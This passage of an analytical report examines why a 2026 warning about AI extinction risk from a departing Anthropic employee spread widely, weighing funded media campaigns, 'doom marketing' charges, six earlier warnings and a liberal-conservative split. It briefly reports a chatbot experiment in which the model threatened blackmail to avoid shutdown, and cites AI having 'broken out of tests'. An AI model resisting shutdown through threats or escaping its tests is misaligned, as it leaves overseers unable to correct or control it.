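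Open Philanthropy replied that AI could do enormous good but that leaders across the political spectrum recognized its risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, correctly said that the donors' support for a concern was no argument against it. He also said that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, but he underestimated the public's fear of extinction. In an Ipsos poll three months earlier, 58% of Americans had said that AI could put humanity's future at risk.

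The campaigns are real and have become more ambitious. For a decade, donors mostly tried to persuade officials, academics and AI researchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. More recently they have paid for videos. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, the British group that endorsed the kill switch bill, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube science program, drew 1.8 million.

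The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks if they devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research. It then got 10 million views. Spartz fits Kuran and Sunstein's description of an availability entrepreneur, though they note that such people usually believe what they say.

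Money was probably not the main cause, because donors were already spending heavily when concern about extinction fell after 2023. The videos came closer in time to the warning's return, but ControlAI's most popular one had about 1% as many views as Coxon's posts. Sacks's comparison with China is also weak, because the United States and China differ in much more than donor spending on AI safety.

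Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that industry-backed groups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate over AI and had made AI more visible to voters in the process. Their spending may also have helped the warning about existential risk return, even though they were trying to defeat it.

Coxon did have help with publicity. He gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee who warns about superintelligence, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the affair "an op". It quoted the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that three of the first people to share the posts worked for advocacy groups linked to grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he had not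 coordinated with any outside group.

Fast sharing by advocates is weak evidence of a plot, because their job is to follow AI news and promote warnings, and they would probably have done the same if the posts had surprised them. Lambert suspected that Coxon had told some groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considers normal practice. He called the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and doubted that anyone involved knew how far it would go. Earlier warnings had publicity too, such as when Hinton announced his departure from Google in The New York Times. Publicity may have been necessary for Coxon to reach so many people, but it does not explain why he reached so many more than others.

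### The "doom marketing" charge

Critics on the left and right suspect that AI companies spread warnings of existential risk in order to make their products seem powerful, distract governments from present harms, and obtain rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking such rules, calling it "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

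In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, makes the fullest argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction. He contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about much greater harm in the future so that present harms look small and only their companies seem able to control the technology. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI law.

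Ordinary lobbying would also produce that order of events, and Kayser-Bril has no evidence of a plan. He thinks executives probably just noticed that the story worked. His theory also fits Europe in 2023 better than Washington in 2026. The Trump administration wanted light regulation, so American companies had few new federal rules to distract anyone from. The warning led to proposals for much stricter rules, including a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

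Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise argues that the industry imposed the story on everyone else. But AI companies also had a motive to exaggerate their products' power in 2024 and 2025, when the warning was fading. That motive can explain the change only if something made it stronger, as Anthropic's coming share sale could have. The Daily Wire suggested another reason, that Anthropic wanted to slow its rivals because OpenAI had just released a model that it said took the lead.

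The companies' reaction is evidence against a deliberate campaign. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" even before Coxon resigned, because the public disliked AI and hated data centers. They most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. That fear was reasonable, though executives might exaggerate their distress to reporters. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and told Axios that he had given up his Anthropic shares and so no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation.

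AI companies can still benefit from a warning they did not arrange. If Congress passed something like the bill Anthropic circulated, the company would operate under rules it had helped to write. Safety advocates called that bill weaker than the main alternative. Kokotajlo denied that safety advocates were trying to help the labs, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of them risked becoming "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies.

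### What six warnings can't establish

The table compares the conditions at the time of each warning. It leaves out campaigning and company interest, which were present to some degree throughout.

| Warning | Majority opposed to local data centers | AI had broken out of tests | Current lab employees backed it publicly | It spoke plainly of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | No | No | Yes, lab heads signed the extinction statement that month | Yes |
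| Leike, May 2024 | No | No | Not comparably | No |
| Adler, January 2025 | No | No | Not comparably | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Opinion was turning | No | Not comparably | No |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, they wrote and signed it | No |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Coxon's warning met all four conditions. The July letter met every one except plain language, so the wording may have mattered more than most commentators think. A story about one young man giving up his job is also easier to tell than one about a petition. Or Coxon may have been lucky. Existential risk can get attention without a data center backlash or break-ins, since Hinton drew worldwide coverage without either, when ChatGPT was new and most people were hearing the warning for the first time.

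Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these six warnings cover at most five of them. Measuring the effect of the break-ins would require two warnings, one from before July and one from after, that were otherwise alike, and no such pair exists. Because Coxon's response was unique, anything unique to him could explain it equally well, including his age and his nearly unused X account.

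The explanations are more convincing together. A cascade needs an audience ready to be alarmed, and the break-ins and the anger at data centers could have created one. Hubinger's reply gave uninformed readers a reason to trust a stranger, but only because Coxon had made a blunt claim that it could confirm. Campaigners could spread the warning quickly once it appeared. Company interest explains the least, because the warning returned when it threatened the companies with regulation.

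### Why liberals became more afraid and conservatives did not

YouGov found that concern about extinction rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. Most of these explanations imply that it should have risen across the political spectrum. The break-ins were equally visible to both groups. Opposition to local data centers grew at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats in the Annenberg survey, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Campaigners also sought conservative allies, and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration on AI as Sanders and Ralph Nader.

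Kuran and Sunstein allow that a cascade can spread through one group but not another, because people trust some sources and distrust others. Politicians gave the two sides very different signals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) noted that Trump and his officials had dismissed questions about safety and stressed the need to beat China. The Daily Wire cited a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who responded to Coxon by calling for regulation. Only three of the 22 were Republicans: Cruz, Rep. Nathaniel Moran and Rep. Anna Paulina Luna.

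Those responses came too late to have created the gap, since Democrats were already more worried about AI in March 2026. Trump's policies are a more plausible cause. Concern about extinction among all Americans began to recover in the first half of 2025, just after he took office and repealed Biden's order on AI. Liberals may have grown more afraid of AI once a president they distrusted was promoting it, while conservatives who trusted him had less reason to worry. But YouGov's two readings can't show whether liberals and conservatives began to diverge when Trump returned to office.
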